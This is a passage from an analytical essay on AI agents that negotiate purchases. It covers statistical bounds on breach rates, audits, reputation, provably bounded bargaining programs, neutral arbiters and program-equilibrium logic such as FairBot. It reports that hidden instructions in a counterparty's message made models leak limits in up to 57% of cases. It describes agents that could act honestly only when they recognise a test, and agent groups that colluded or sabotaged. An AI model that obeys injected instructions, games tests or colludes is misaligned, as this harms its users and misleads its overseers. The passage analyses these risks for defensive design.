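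Leaks of confidential information are harder to score because they can occur in ordinary prose. Liu puts distinctive strings, such as an account balance or a licence number, in the agent's notes, and the program searches outgoing messages for them. It counts the user's limit as disclosed when the figure appears in the same sentence as words such as "the lowest we can accept". Proposing the figure without such words does not count as disclosure.

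The other side follows a fixed formula and takes its wording from templates, so every agent faces the same opponent and the tester can measure how much a single sentence changes the result. A careful rule-based agent obtained 70% of the surplus that a faithful agent could achieve. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit and changed nothing else, its share fell to zero. Two language models lost about 30 percentage points in the same kind of comparison, counting only cases where both versions reached a deal and the original version had not revealed the limit.

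To pass a scenario, an agent had to reach the right outcome, which was sometimes to walk away, without breaching the user's limit, authority or confidences. The 17 language models passed between 6% and 75% of scenarios. The rule-based agent passed 92%, although Liu wrote it with inside knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Models that closed more deals also tended to pass more scenarios, so the share of deals closed is a fair guide for choosing between models. It is a poor guide to whether a particular deal is sound, because even the best model had a breach in 18% of its agreements, and the worst had one in 96%.

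A strict marking program can check only what can be determined from a log. It misses a limit disclosed in a paraphrase, and nobody had checked its detectors by hand, so the true number of leaks is uncertain and probably higher. Liu also designed a check for false claims to the counterparty, the seller's main worry about truthfulness, but it needs an AI judge and does not contribute to the published results.

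### Models that have since been replaced

Much of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. GPT-4o-mini, used in the MIT competition, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, used in the chip-trading study, date from 2024. Opus 4.5, used in Anthropic's office market, was no longer the company's frontier model when the results appeared in April 2026. The newest commercial models in these experiments are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both tested in *Used Car Salesbots?*. None of the experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Clubic, OpenAI's personal agents already run on.

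Some weaknesses will probably matter less in newer models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, loss-making contracts almost disappeared between the weakest and strongest groups. Honesty did not improve in the same way, so a seller should not assume that a more capable agent is more honest. Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score of the five models in *Used Car Salesbots?*, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the older GPT-5.2. Liu found no statistically significant link between a model's size and how well it kept any of its duties, though the comparison covered only two families of open models.

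### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Suppose a new agent goes through *n* trial negotiations without a breach. That does not show a breach rate of zero, because a rare fault could have failed to appear by luck. If the agent breaks its word in a fraction *p* of negotiations, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in any of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

By the usual convention, a tester rejects any value of *p* that would make such a lucky run less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound

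p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 300 clean runs bound the breach rate at 1%, and 30,000 bound it at 0.01%. Every tenfold improvement in the guarantee takes ten times as many runs.

Testing is often affordable. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports a cost of roughly $1,000 for about 1,300 negotiations across its four commercial models, including the judging, or some 80 cents each. At that rate, 300 runs cost about $240 and 30,000 about $24,000. A large marketplace could easily afford the second figure, but if it hosted a million negotiations a month, a breach rate of 0.01% would still allow 100 breaches. The bicycle seller could safely ignore that risk, but a firm that would lose $40 million if a supplier's agent went back on its word would face an expected loss of $4,000 per contract.

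Ruling out a rare breach takes many more runs than ranking agents does. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to pick out the same winner at least 95% of the time. If a test of that size found no breaches, the true breach rate could still be as high as 3% with 100 negotiations, or 1.5% with 200. Similarly, Liang and Xu's strongest models had a 0.0% rate of loss-making contracts, but the true rate could be as high as 0.1% even if those models had accounted for 3,000 of the 9,840 negotiations and all 3,000 were independent.

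The independence of test scenarios is also easy to overstate. Liu's main test has 1,435 scenarios, but they come from only 205 situations, each with seven variants that share the same figures. If an agent passed them all, the right value of *n* would be between 205 and 1,435, and the bound between 1.5% and 0.2%. Running one scenario 300 times would show that the agent is reliable in that scenario, but very little about how it behaves in others.

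The seller should also ask how many tests the agent's supplier ran before publishing one with no breaches. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its agent, each with a true breach rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a breach, so the chance that at least one does is nearly two in three. Publishing only that version's result would be accurate but worthless as evidence. An independent tester, or a rule that companies must register tests before running them, would prevent this selective reporting.

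### Why live negotiations can be worse than tests

The 3/n bound applies to the mixture of opponents and situations in the test, but a real counterparty can look for the worst case. If one opening message in 10,000 makes a buyer's agent reveal his limit, random testing would put the leak rate at 0.01%, but a seller who finds that message can send it every time and succeed every time. If she can obtain the same agent, she can search for the message in private. Since many users' agents run on the same model, the same message may work on thousands of buyers.

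The experiments suggest that such searches would succeed. In Liu's test, an instruction hidden in the other side's message raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent, while false deadlines and invented company policies made almost no difference. The models followed the hidden instruction in 5% to 57% of cases. Liu's messages were fixed in advance, and an opponent who adapted them to a particular model could presumably do better. Testers can hire people to attack an agent before its release, but if the agent survives 300 attacks, that only limits how often attackers of similar skill and persistence are likely to succeed.

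Updates cause a different problem, because a new version starts with no trials (*n* = 0). Nothing in the mathematics supports carrying over the old version's record, though a supplier could argue that small changes rarely affect bargaining. The profit-trained version of Qwen3-8B had the same origins as the ordinary model but treated its counterparties quite differently. If a supplier releases a new version every month, repeating the 30,000 trials each time would cost about $290,000 a year at 80 cents a run, and the seller would have no up-to-date bound while each round was under way.

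The bound weakens most if the agent can recognise a test. Trial negotiations are often recognisable by their round numbers, invented companies, rigid reply formats and opponents that answer instantly. A dishonest supplier could program its agent to keep its word in deals under $1,000, where most testing takes place, and break it in larger ones. The same pattern could arise unintentionally if training had rewarded good conduct mainly in situations that resemble tests. Further trials would not help, because they would contain the same cues. The 300 clean runs would bound the breach rate in tests but not in live deals.

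Tests of one negotiation at a time also miss what happens when many agents interact. Two agents that each bargain sensibly could learn to keep prices high at the expense of other buyers. Firms have raised concerns about such collusion with France's competition authority, according to Clubic. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges that very little is known about how agents behave in such complex settings. The company's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and the company warns that harmless quirks in single agents could add up to harmful results.

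### Auditing live deals

Defenders of testing reasonably reply that it can continue after release. A marketplace can pick finished negotiations at random and run their logs through a checker like Liu's. Because the marketplace chooses which deals to audit after they end, an agent cannot behave well only in those deals. The sampled negotiations also involve the agent versions people are using and real opponents, with whatever tricks those opponents have discovered.

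Large marketplaces can gather audit evidence faster than small ones. One that hosts a million negotiations a month and audits 1% of them collects 10,000 logs, enough to put an upper bound of 0.03% on the breach rate if all are clean. If every agent ran on one model and its supplier released an update, the marketplace would collect 300 logs from the new version in about a day. It could cap the value of deals on that first day and raise the cap as clean audits accumulated. A marketplace with 1,000 negotiations a month would have to audit nearly a third of them to get 300 logs in a month.

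Auditors can also disguise trials as ordinary business. Anthropic's office market came close to this design, since all four copies used the same people, goods and procedure, and Anthropic did not tell participants which one was real until they had completed a survey. A marketplace could place a few fake listings among real ones and see how buyers' agents behaved. However, an agent might notice that a seller has no history, and real buyers would sometimes waste time on the fake listings.

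Audits also have weaknesses. To check whether agents stayed within their authority, the auditor has to know both sides' confidential limits. An auditor who checks logs one at a time would still miss information leaked through the pattern of offers. A counterparty who discovers a new trick can keep using it until an audit covers one of the affected deals, which takes 100 such deals on average if 1% are audited.

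### What reputation adds

An audit tells the marketplace that an agent has broken its word, but on its own it gives nobody a reason to behave better. Reputation supplies the reason if a bad record costs its owner future business. Suppose breaking a promise gains a party *g*, the chance that others find out is *q*, and the loss of business would then cost *L*. A party that cares only about money will keep its word if

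q × L > g.

*g* is $40 for the buyer who reopens the price of the bicycle. The seller sees at once what he has done and can report it, so *q* is close to 1, and a reputation worth $50 would be enough to restrain him. But a victim does not see the misuse of a confidence. If the 1% audit were the only way to detect it, deterring a gain of $40 would take a reputation worth more than $4,000, and very few people who buy one bicycle have that much at stake. Reputation works best for breaches the counterparty can see, such as late payment, and adds much less for the misuse of confidential information.

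The agent's supplier has far more to lose than any of its users. A person may buy a bicycle once in ten years, while the supplier may handle thousands of purchases a day. If the marketplace keeps the record under the supplier's name and the software version, each user's deals add to it, and a new customer's agent starts with a history. This also answers part of Hu and colleagues' objection that an operator can replace everything behind a rated name, since a changed agent would count as a new version with an empty record. The record would not cover the user's own instructions, which can decide who gets most of the surplus, as the supply-chain experiment showed. A supplier may also gain customers from a reputation for driving hard bargains, in which case the record has to count breaches separately from prices.

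The inequality also justifies the concern in *Tempting the Agent* about one large betrayal. A reputation worth $5,000 can secure a promise that the agent would gain $40 by breaking, but not one that it would gain $20,000 by breaking. The caps on transaction value in *Intelligent AI Delegation* follow the same logic, provided that they limit the total value of an agent's open deals. Otherwise an agent with a $5,000 reputation could break 500 promises, gaining $40 from each, before the first complaint reached anyone.

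## The case for a small, provable bargaining program

The language model can handle the conversation while a separate bargaining subroutine, perhaps ten lines long, decides every offer, acceptance and exit. The subroutine sets prices by arithmetic and never reads the messages, so no message can make it give way. Testing an agent that does read them can't guarantee this, because even after thirty thousand trials without a failure, an untried message might still work. The subroutine is also short enough for its behavior to be proved mathematically, and such a proof covers every possible opponent, including those a tester would not think of.

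### Rules for conceding

Programs of this kind are older than chatbots. In 1998, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, described agents for a British Telecom process that prepared quotes for customers' networks. Agents for the sales, design, legal and survey departments bargained with one another, and with outside firms that vetted customers, over matters such as price, quality and delivery time. Formulas produced their offers. Take a buyer who will pay anything from *m* up to a limit *L* and must finish by time *T*. His agent's offer at time *t* is

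m + α(t)(L − m), with α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the opening offer. α(t) then rises to exactly 1 at the deadline, when the agent offers its limit, and β sets the shape of the rise. If the range is $250 to $400, there are ten rounds and κ = 0, then a β of 1 raises the offer by $15 a round. With a β of 0.2, the offer is only $275 in round 7 and most of the concession comes near the end, a style negotiation scholars call Boulware. With a β of 5, the offer reaches $345 in round 1. The agent accepts the other side's offer once it is at least as good for the agent as the one it was about to make.

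Faratin and colleagues also let agents imitate the other side, concede faster as money or other resources ran short, and combine such tactics by weighted average. Every tactic keeps its offer inside the range, so any weighted average of those offers stays inside it too, and the limit holds. Other promises are easier to break, such as a promise never to take back a concession. If the seller raises her price by 5%, a buyer's agent that imitates her lowers its own offer in reply.

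### A model that only talks

Language models gave this work a new use. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, had models buy 930 real products from a seller running on ChatGPT. The models bid badly. GPT-4 opened at 90% of its budget on average, and almost every model lost money overall, although its instructions told it never to pay more than the budget. The researchers then took the numbers away from the models. In turn *t*, out of a maximum of *t*ₘ turns, a formula set the offer at

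p = (0.5 + 0.5t/tₘ) × B,

where *B* is the budget, and the model only put the offer into words. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 26.67% to 88.88%. Phi-2, a small model without training for conversation, had completed 47 of the 930 negotiations in a valid form. With the formula it completed 890.

That result is dated, and part of it came from a weak opponent. Buyers using the formula took well over 100% of the available surplus, which was possible only because the ChatGPT seller kept selling below cost. For about one product in twenty, the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so no sensible deal existed, yet the seller agreed to between 66% and 88% of those sales. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that the formula often did worse than a plain prompted model against a seller running on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Offers that rise in a straight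 line from half the budget can prolong the talks until they fail, especially with an impatient seller.

Newer models also stay within a budget more reliably without help. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 faced a seller who begged for more money. It never overpaid and still reached a deal 89% of the time. The published margins of error imply about 510 negotiations, so by the 3/n rule the true rate of overpaying could be as high as 0.6%. Other recent models are less reliable. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a seller, sold below cost in 36% of negotiations. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did so in 15%, until further training reduced the measured rate to zero. Compared with 2024, the case for a small program therefore rests less on better prices and more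 on certainty.

Designers still separate the price from the message. *FishBargain* (2025), an agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, draws each counter-offer at random between a lower and an upper bound and has a language model write the message. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lets the model set prices but requires every binding offer to be a separate structured command, so software can detect an offer that breaks a limit without interpreting prose. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test with simulated opponents, a program picks the opponent's price and instructs a language model to repeat it exactly. A model can fail to follow this instruction, so the safest design sends the binding price in its own field and treats the prose as non-binding.

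### Ten rounds for one bicycle

Suppose that in round *t* the bicycle buyer's agent offers 250 + 15*t* dollars and the seller's agent asks for 450 − 15*t*. They start at $265 and $435. By round 6 they are at $340 and $360, and in round 7 the buyer's offer of $355 exceeds the seller's asking price of $345. If both agents send their numbers at the same moment and split the difference, the price is $350. If the seller's agent goes first in each round, the buyer's agent accepts $345, and if the buyer's agent goes first, the seller's agent accepts $355.

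It is easy to prove by induction that the buying agent never offers or accepts more than $400. Its offer in round *t* is 250 + 15*t* dollars. This is true in round 1, when the agent offers 250 + 15. If it is true in round *t* and the agent adds $15, the next offer is 250 + 15(*t* + 1), so it is true in every round the agent reaches. The agent plays at most ten rounds, so no offer exceeds 250 + 150 = $400. It accepts an asking price only if that price is no higher than its own offer for the round, so it cannot accept more than $400 either.

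The agent also never retracts a concession, because each offer is $15 above the last. It stops by round 10, because the number of rounds left falls by one each round and cannot go below zero.

The seller cares most about what happens after an acceptance. The program halts at that point, so it cannot return a new price of $310 once she has fitted the child-seat mount. This protects her only if the rest of the buyer's assistant sends her what the program returns.

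The proof does not need a straight line. Suppose a language model suggests a price *x*, and the program sends

min(L, max(previous offer, x)).

No suggestion, however foolish, can then break the limit or take back a concession. Xia and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the model itself chooses the fractions of the budget. A firm can therefore let a model negotiate flexibly within provable bounds, which addresses much of the complaint about rigid offers. However, a seller who fools the model can still talk it up to the limit.

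### When the rule has more states

Real agents have to keep track of more than a round number. For example, one of the tactics from 1998 recalculates the deadline as sellers come and go, so the deadline may keep moving back and never arrive.

A user may also change his mind. Suppose the buyer's agent has offered $385 under a limit of $400, and the offer stands until the seller replies. The buyer then finds a cheaper bicycle and cuts his limit to $360, but the seller accepts the $385 offer. The deal exceeds the buyer's current limit even though each step followed the rules. Liu also found this kind of breach.

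Model checking finds such sequences automatically. An engineer lists the agent's possible states and the events that move it between them, including everything the seller might do. Software then explores every state the agent can reach from the start. It either confirms that none breaks the promise or prints the sequence of events that leads to the breach. For example, an agent might have ten rounds, 31 possible asking prices, two possible limits and five modes (bargaining, waiting for the user, accepted, paid and withdrawn). It would have at most 10 × 31 × 2 × 5 = 3,100 states, which a laptop can check almost at once.

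In the example, the printed sequence would show the designers, before release, that two promises conflict. When the buyer cuts his limit below the standing offer, his agent cannot both stay within the new limit and refuse to retract a concession. The designers have to choose which promise takes priority, for instance by letting the old limit govern any offer still open.

But the number of states grows quickly. Two such negotiations at once have up to 9.6 million combined states, and three have about 30 billion, so checking even the promise that an agent never buys two bicycles requires a simplified model that leaves out most of the detail. A language model has billions of weights and endless possible messages, far too many to check exhaustively. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the AI safety researcher davidad hoped that AI could guide a checker through much larger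 systems, affecting how long the check takes but not whether its answer is correct. People would still have to get the formal specification right, because the check would only show whether the system meets it.

### The cost of publishing the whole rule

With the rule 250 + 15t, a user who published his program so that the seller could check the proof would lose money. A seller who knows the rule refuses everything until round 10 and then takes $400, which leaves the buyer with nothing instead of about $50. Waiting from round 7 to round 10 raises her gain from $55 to $100. Waiting is worthwhile unless each round of delay reduces the value of that gain by more than 18%, which is unlikely when software can get through ten rounds in seconds.

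Hiding the shape of the curve helps little, because every time-based rule in the 1998 family reaches the buyer's limit at the deadline. A seller who knows only the deadline can wait until then. The 2024 formula is worse because it opens at half the budget, so a seller who recognises it can work out the budget by doubling the first offer.

Designers already build agents that exploit the end of a negotiation. The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) can play a "final-counter gambit", in which it holds out until the second-to-last round and then names a price equal to the opponent's value. The same agent accepts any gain in the final round, so an opponent who knew its rule could offer it almost nothing.

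The buyer does better if his agent keeps its last round secret. Suppose the agent still offers 250 + 15t but picks its last round at random from rounds 7 to 10. In round 7 the seller can take $355 and gain $55. If she waits for round 8, the agent is still there with probability 3/4, so her expected gain is 3/4 × $70 = $52.50. Her expected gain falls to $42.50 if she waits for round 9 and $25 if she waits for round 10, so she settles in round 7. But a seller with a limit of $380 cannot profit before round 9, and half the time the agent will have left by then, so secrecy loses some good deals.

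All three promises still hold for this agent. It never offers more than $400, never retracts a concession and stops by round 10. The user can therefore publish the invariants, the statements that hold whatever happens, and hide the parameters, which are the limit *L*, the starting price *a*, the step *c* and the last round *N*. The proof also works with letters in place of numbers. If the offer in round *t* is *a* + *ct* and *c* is at least zero, every offer through round *N* stays within *L* whenever *a* + *cN* ≤ *L*. The seller can check this proof against the public code without learning any of the values. She still needs evidence that the buyer's agent is running this code with permitted values, which special hardware or cryptography would have to provide without revealing the limit.

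Publishing invariants can put the buyer at some disadvantage. A seller who knows that the buyer's agent will never lower its $340 offer can look for other buyers in the meantime, risking only that the agent leaves. The buyer might accept this disadvantage because she, in turn, can plan around his offers.

### An arbiter for both sides

Both parties could send their limits to a neutral program, instead of hiding one side's program from the other's. In a draft, davidad imagined a very large-scale version of this, a "bargaining solver" that would calculate how well each stakeholder fares under every candidate policy for a powerful AI system. It would then pick a policy from which nobody could gain without someone else losing, and people would review the choice before putting it into effect. In March 2024, davidad marked the draft as largely outdated.

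Arbiters for ordinary purchases are much simpler. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes one that bars language models from filling in the numbers. The buyer's side records a private spending ceiling, and the seller's software submits a private floor. If the ceiling is above the catalogue price, the arbiter lowers it to that price. If the floor does not exceed the ceiling, the arbiter sets the price halfway between them. For a holiday package with a catalogue price of $1,050, a ceiling of $1,000 and a floor of $910, the price is $955. With a ceiling of $900, the arbiter reports no agreement. The buyer must separately approve any deal before payment.

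Each side can predict exactly what the arbiter will do with its number, and neither sees the other's. Cognizant concedes that the price can still reveal the other side's number. The seller knows its floor ($910) and the price ($955), so it can calculate the buyer's ceiling as 2 × 955 − 910 = $1,000. It learns this too late to change the current deal, but could use it in the next one. A buyer's agent could also try different ceilings until it found the floor. The hotel demonstration in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) restricts repeated attempts for identical booking conditions, but an agent might learn nearly as much by moving the dates by a day.

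Cognizant also concedes that nothing stops a party from misreporting its limit, and splitting the difference rewards any misstatement that doesn't lose the sale.

How far would sensible parties go? Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed sealed offers of this kind. In the version that matches the arbiter, which *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) also studies, both sides bid at once and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. Let the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* each be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, with each party knowing only its own. In one equilibrium, where neither party gains by bidding differently, the bids are

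buyer: (2/3)v + 1/12  
seller: (2/3)c + 1/4.

A buyer who raises his bid *b* slightly gains v − b on each extra trade he wins, but pays half of the increase on every trade he would have made anyway. The seller's bids are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, so the two effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, and solving for *b* gives the formula. The same reasoning works for the seller.

The buyer's bid reaches the seller's only if (2/3)(v − c) is at least 1/6, so trade occurs only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens for 9/32 of all pairs, or 28%, although a sale would benefit half of them. The lost sales are the ones with the smallest gains, so the parties still realise an average gain of 9/64 per pair out of a possible 1/6, which is 27/32, or about 84%.

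For the bicycle, suppose each party knows only that the other's limit lies somewhere between $250 and $450. The buyer with a limit of $400 bids about $367, the seller with a limit of $300 asks about $333, and they trade at $350. A buyer with a limit of $340 would bid only $327, below the seller's $333, so the sale would fail even though it would have created a surplus of $40.

### A limit that no code removes

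A cleverer formula cannot recover all these lost sales. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for parties who care only about expected gains in money. In their setting, each side privately knows its own value, the two values are independent and vary continuously, and their possible ranges overlap, so a sale might or might not make sense. No bargaining rule can then meet all of these conditions:

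- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Each party does best by acting as the rule expects.
- Both parties take part willingly.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

For the uniform values above, they also showed that 84% is the most that any voluntary rule without a subsidy can achieve on average.

Dropping the ban on outside money is expensive. Whenever the buyer's declared limit is higher than the seller's, a marketplace could charge the buyer the seller's limit and pay the seller the buyer's limit. Neither could gain by lying, because neither one's declaration affects the price they themselves pay or receive. But the bicycle buyer would pay $300, the seller would receive $400, and the marketplace would have to supply the $100 difference, which is the entire surplus. Two friends could also declare limits that are absurdly far apart and share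 the marketplace's money.

A marketplace could instead quote a fixed price of $350 and let each side say yes or no. Each side would do best to answer honestly, whatever the other side did, and the marketplace would pay no subsidy. However, it would miss every worthwhile sale in which both limits are above $350 or both are below it. With limits spread evenly between $250 and $450, the fixed price captures 75% of the possible gains, nine percentage points less than the midpoint rule.

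A proof about an arbiter's code can therefore show that it computes the midpoint, keeps the reports secret and never sets a price beyond a declared limit, but not that the declared limits are true or that the parties will make every worthwhile deal. No operator can guarantee all of this without a subsidy, however carefully it has verified the software. The theorem does not favor language models over a small program, because it applies equally to language models and to people haggling in person.

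### Checking moves instead of choosing them

A lighter option leaves the numbers to the language models and puts a small program between them to check their messages. Albayaydh and Zhao designed such a checker for two common standards, Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to pass tasks to one another, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools and data. Neither standard has rules about bargaining. The checker sends back any message that breaks a fixed rule, and it flags suspicious messages but lets them through. Unlike model checking, it examines only the messages that actually arrive.

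In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other valued them the opposite way. If each takes all of the good it values more, they earn the maximum of 400 points between them. An even split of both goods earns 300, or 75% of the maximum. The agents bargained 30 times in free conversation, 30 times with fixed message formats and 30 times with the formats and the checker.

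Adding the checker to the formats made the results less variable. The standard deviation of the share of the maximum fell from 0.152 to 0.083 with a small Llama model and from 0.066 to 0.058 with a larger one. Albayaydh and Zhao call this their most robust finding, but the second drop is so small that it could be due to chance. Free conversation had standard deviations of 0.102 and 0.093, so the formats alone made the small model's results less predictable, and most of the checker's improvement only offset that increase. The free-conversation figures leave out failed negotiations, though, while every negotiation with formats ended in agreement. The checker hardly changed the average result, which went from 76% to 78% of the maximum with one model and from 84% to 83% with the other.

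The rules also need care. One of them forbids an agent from making an offer that is worse for itself twice in a row unless it states a reason. The provable buyer program from the bicycle sale concedes $15 a round, so it would have to state reasons for its offers.

### When the inputs are wrong

A proof about a program doesn't establish that its inputs are correct, and a language model often supplies them. One of the models in Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions rarely bid its exact value, and verifying the auction software would not have changed that. A proof also wouldn't help the bicycle buyer if his agent gave the program the wrong limit, such as $450.

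This objection is serious for the user but much less so for the counterparty. With a limit of $450, the buyer's program still never retracts an offer, reopens a price or continues past round 10. The seller can fit the child-seat mount without knowing whether the assistant understood the buyer. She suffers only if he discovers a misunderstanding and refuses to pay, in which case her problem is with the buyer rather than the program.

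The model that writes the messages doesn't need to see the buyer's limit. The buyer can type it into a form, as he would in an online auction, and confirm it before the talks start. If the model receives only the item's description, the conversation so far and the next offer, it can't disclose the limit, although the other side may still infer it from the pattern of offers.

Incoming messages are harder to handle. The program can't compare an offer like "I could do $345 if you collect today, otherwise $365" with anything until the two prices and the condition have been converted into data. If both agents send their offers as structured commands, this problem is solved for price but remains for every term the format lacks. Cognizant acknowledges that its midpoint rule may not represent timing, quality, cancellation terms or risk.

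Faratin and colleagues handled several terms by giving each one a weight and adding up the scores, and a program can be proven to refuse any package that scores too low. But somebody has to choose the weights. If the language model sets the value of collection today at $50 when the buyer would pay only $20 for it, the program may give up $30 too much and still do everything it was proven to do. Few such judgements are needed to sell a used bicycle with one price and one deadline, but a supply contract with forty clauses needs many, and a firm would again be relying on the language model for most of them.

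## The case for programs that read each other

A provable bargaining program can guarantee only behavior that does not depend on the other side's program, such as never reopening a price. It cannot guarantee that it will pay if and only if the seller's program is going to ship, because it has no access to the seller's code. Programs that could read each other's code before acting could make such guarantees, and some deals that two strangers would sensibly refuse would become safe.

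ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a British public research programme on AI agents, lists the ability to see another agent's code and simulate its behaviour among the advantages that agents have over people. The plan's open research questions still include whether this ability widens the range of possible deals in practice, and the February 2026 version dropped game theory for AI as a core pillar.

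### An exchange by post

Suppose the bicycle's buyer and seller live in different cities and have agreed on $350. At noon on Friday, the buyer's agent should send the money and the seller's agent should hand the bicycle to a courier. Neither agent can see what the other has done until it is too late, nobody will enforce the deal, and the two will never trade again. The buyer would pay at most $400 and the seller would accept no less than $300, so their gains are as follows.

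| | Buyer pays | Buyer keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships | Seller $50, buyer $50 | Seller −$300, buyer $400 |
| Seller keeps the bicycle | Seller $350, buyer −$350 | Seller $0, buyer $0 |

If the buyer pays, the seller gains $350 by keeping the bicycle and only $50 by shipping it. If he doesn't pay, keeping it saves her from a $300 loss. The buyer reasons the same way, so both hold back and gain nothing, although each would gain $50 if they traded. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which shipping or paying is "cooperating" and holding back is "defecting".

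In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each user submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither user gains by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own, cooperates if it is, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and traces the idea to earlier work by Howard and McAfee. When both users submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each user gains $50. If the buyer submits anything else, the seller's program keeps the bicycle, so the buyer gains at most zero. The same holds for the seller, so the pair is an equilibrium.

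However, it breaks very easily. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect if one has an extra comment in its code, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Commercial agents would hardly ever match, since they come from different suppliers and hold different users' settings. A program could carry a list of approved source code, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

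### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could assess unfamiliar code. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect against it.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each seems to need proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on without end. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty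 predicted that the search for a proof would fail.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write □P for "P has a proof" and ⊢ P for "the system proves P". The theorem says that

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. A reliable system therefore cannot prove the "if" statement for every P, even though it sounds safe to say about any statement. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. If a system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true," then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A system can prove the "if" statement for the two FairBots because their code makes it true.

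Let S mean "the seller's program ships" and B mean "the buyer's program pays". Barasz and colleagues' argument then has five steps.

1. The buyer's code says that he pays if S has a proof, and the seller's code says that she ships if B has one. Anyone who reads the code can therefore prove □S → B and □B → S.
2. If both S and B have proofs, both happen: (□S ∧ □B) → (S ∧ B).
3. A proof of "S and B" yields a proof of each part: □(S ∧ B) → (□S ∧ □B).
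4. Putting steps 3 and 2 together gives □(S ∧ B) → (S ∧ B).
5. Step 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the system proves S ∧ B.

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each program finds the part showing that the other will cooperate, so one sends the bicycle and the other sends the money. The proof does not require the programs to have identical source code, so they can be written in different languages and even use somewhat different rules of proof.

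Löb's theorem can still look like a trick, so here is its proof, which replaces the endless chain with one sentence that refers to itself. Let C stand for "both cooperate". A standard construction in logic produces a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with the proof of Ψ, this gives a proof of C, and by step 4, if C has a proof, then C is true. So if Ψ has a proof, then C. That is exactly what Ψ means, so the system has proved Ψ, and C follows.

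An equilibrium also requires that no player gains by switching programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this as a separate check. FairBot passes because it defects against any program that is going to defect, so a player who switches to such a program gains at most zero.

### Kinder programs that do worse

Mutual defection would also have been consistent with both programs' code. FairBots avoid it because each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues examined the reverse rule, under which a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other if their proof searches are long enough, even though the rule seems more generous. Löb's theorem applies to defection in this case, so each program finds a proof that the other will defect.

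Critch and colleagues also conjectured that the generous program would lose to a FairBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the generous program cooperates. A seller who submitted the generous program against a buyer's FairBot would ship the bicycle and receive nothing.

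Unconditional promises are even riskier. Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was wasteful because it cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so they designed PrudentBot to exploit those programs. Before cooperating, PrudentBot must also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but a buyer whose readable code always pays would lose his $350 to it. Publishing code is therefore safe only if the code protects its user from programs like PrudentBot.

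### Searches that have to stop

Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with proofs of any length, while a real program has to give up at some point. Critch adapted the theorem to limited searches. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with search limit k, such as "two FairBots with this limit cooperate". Critch proved that if

⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

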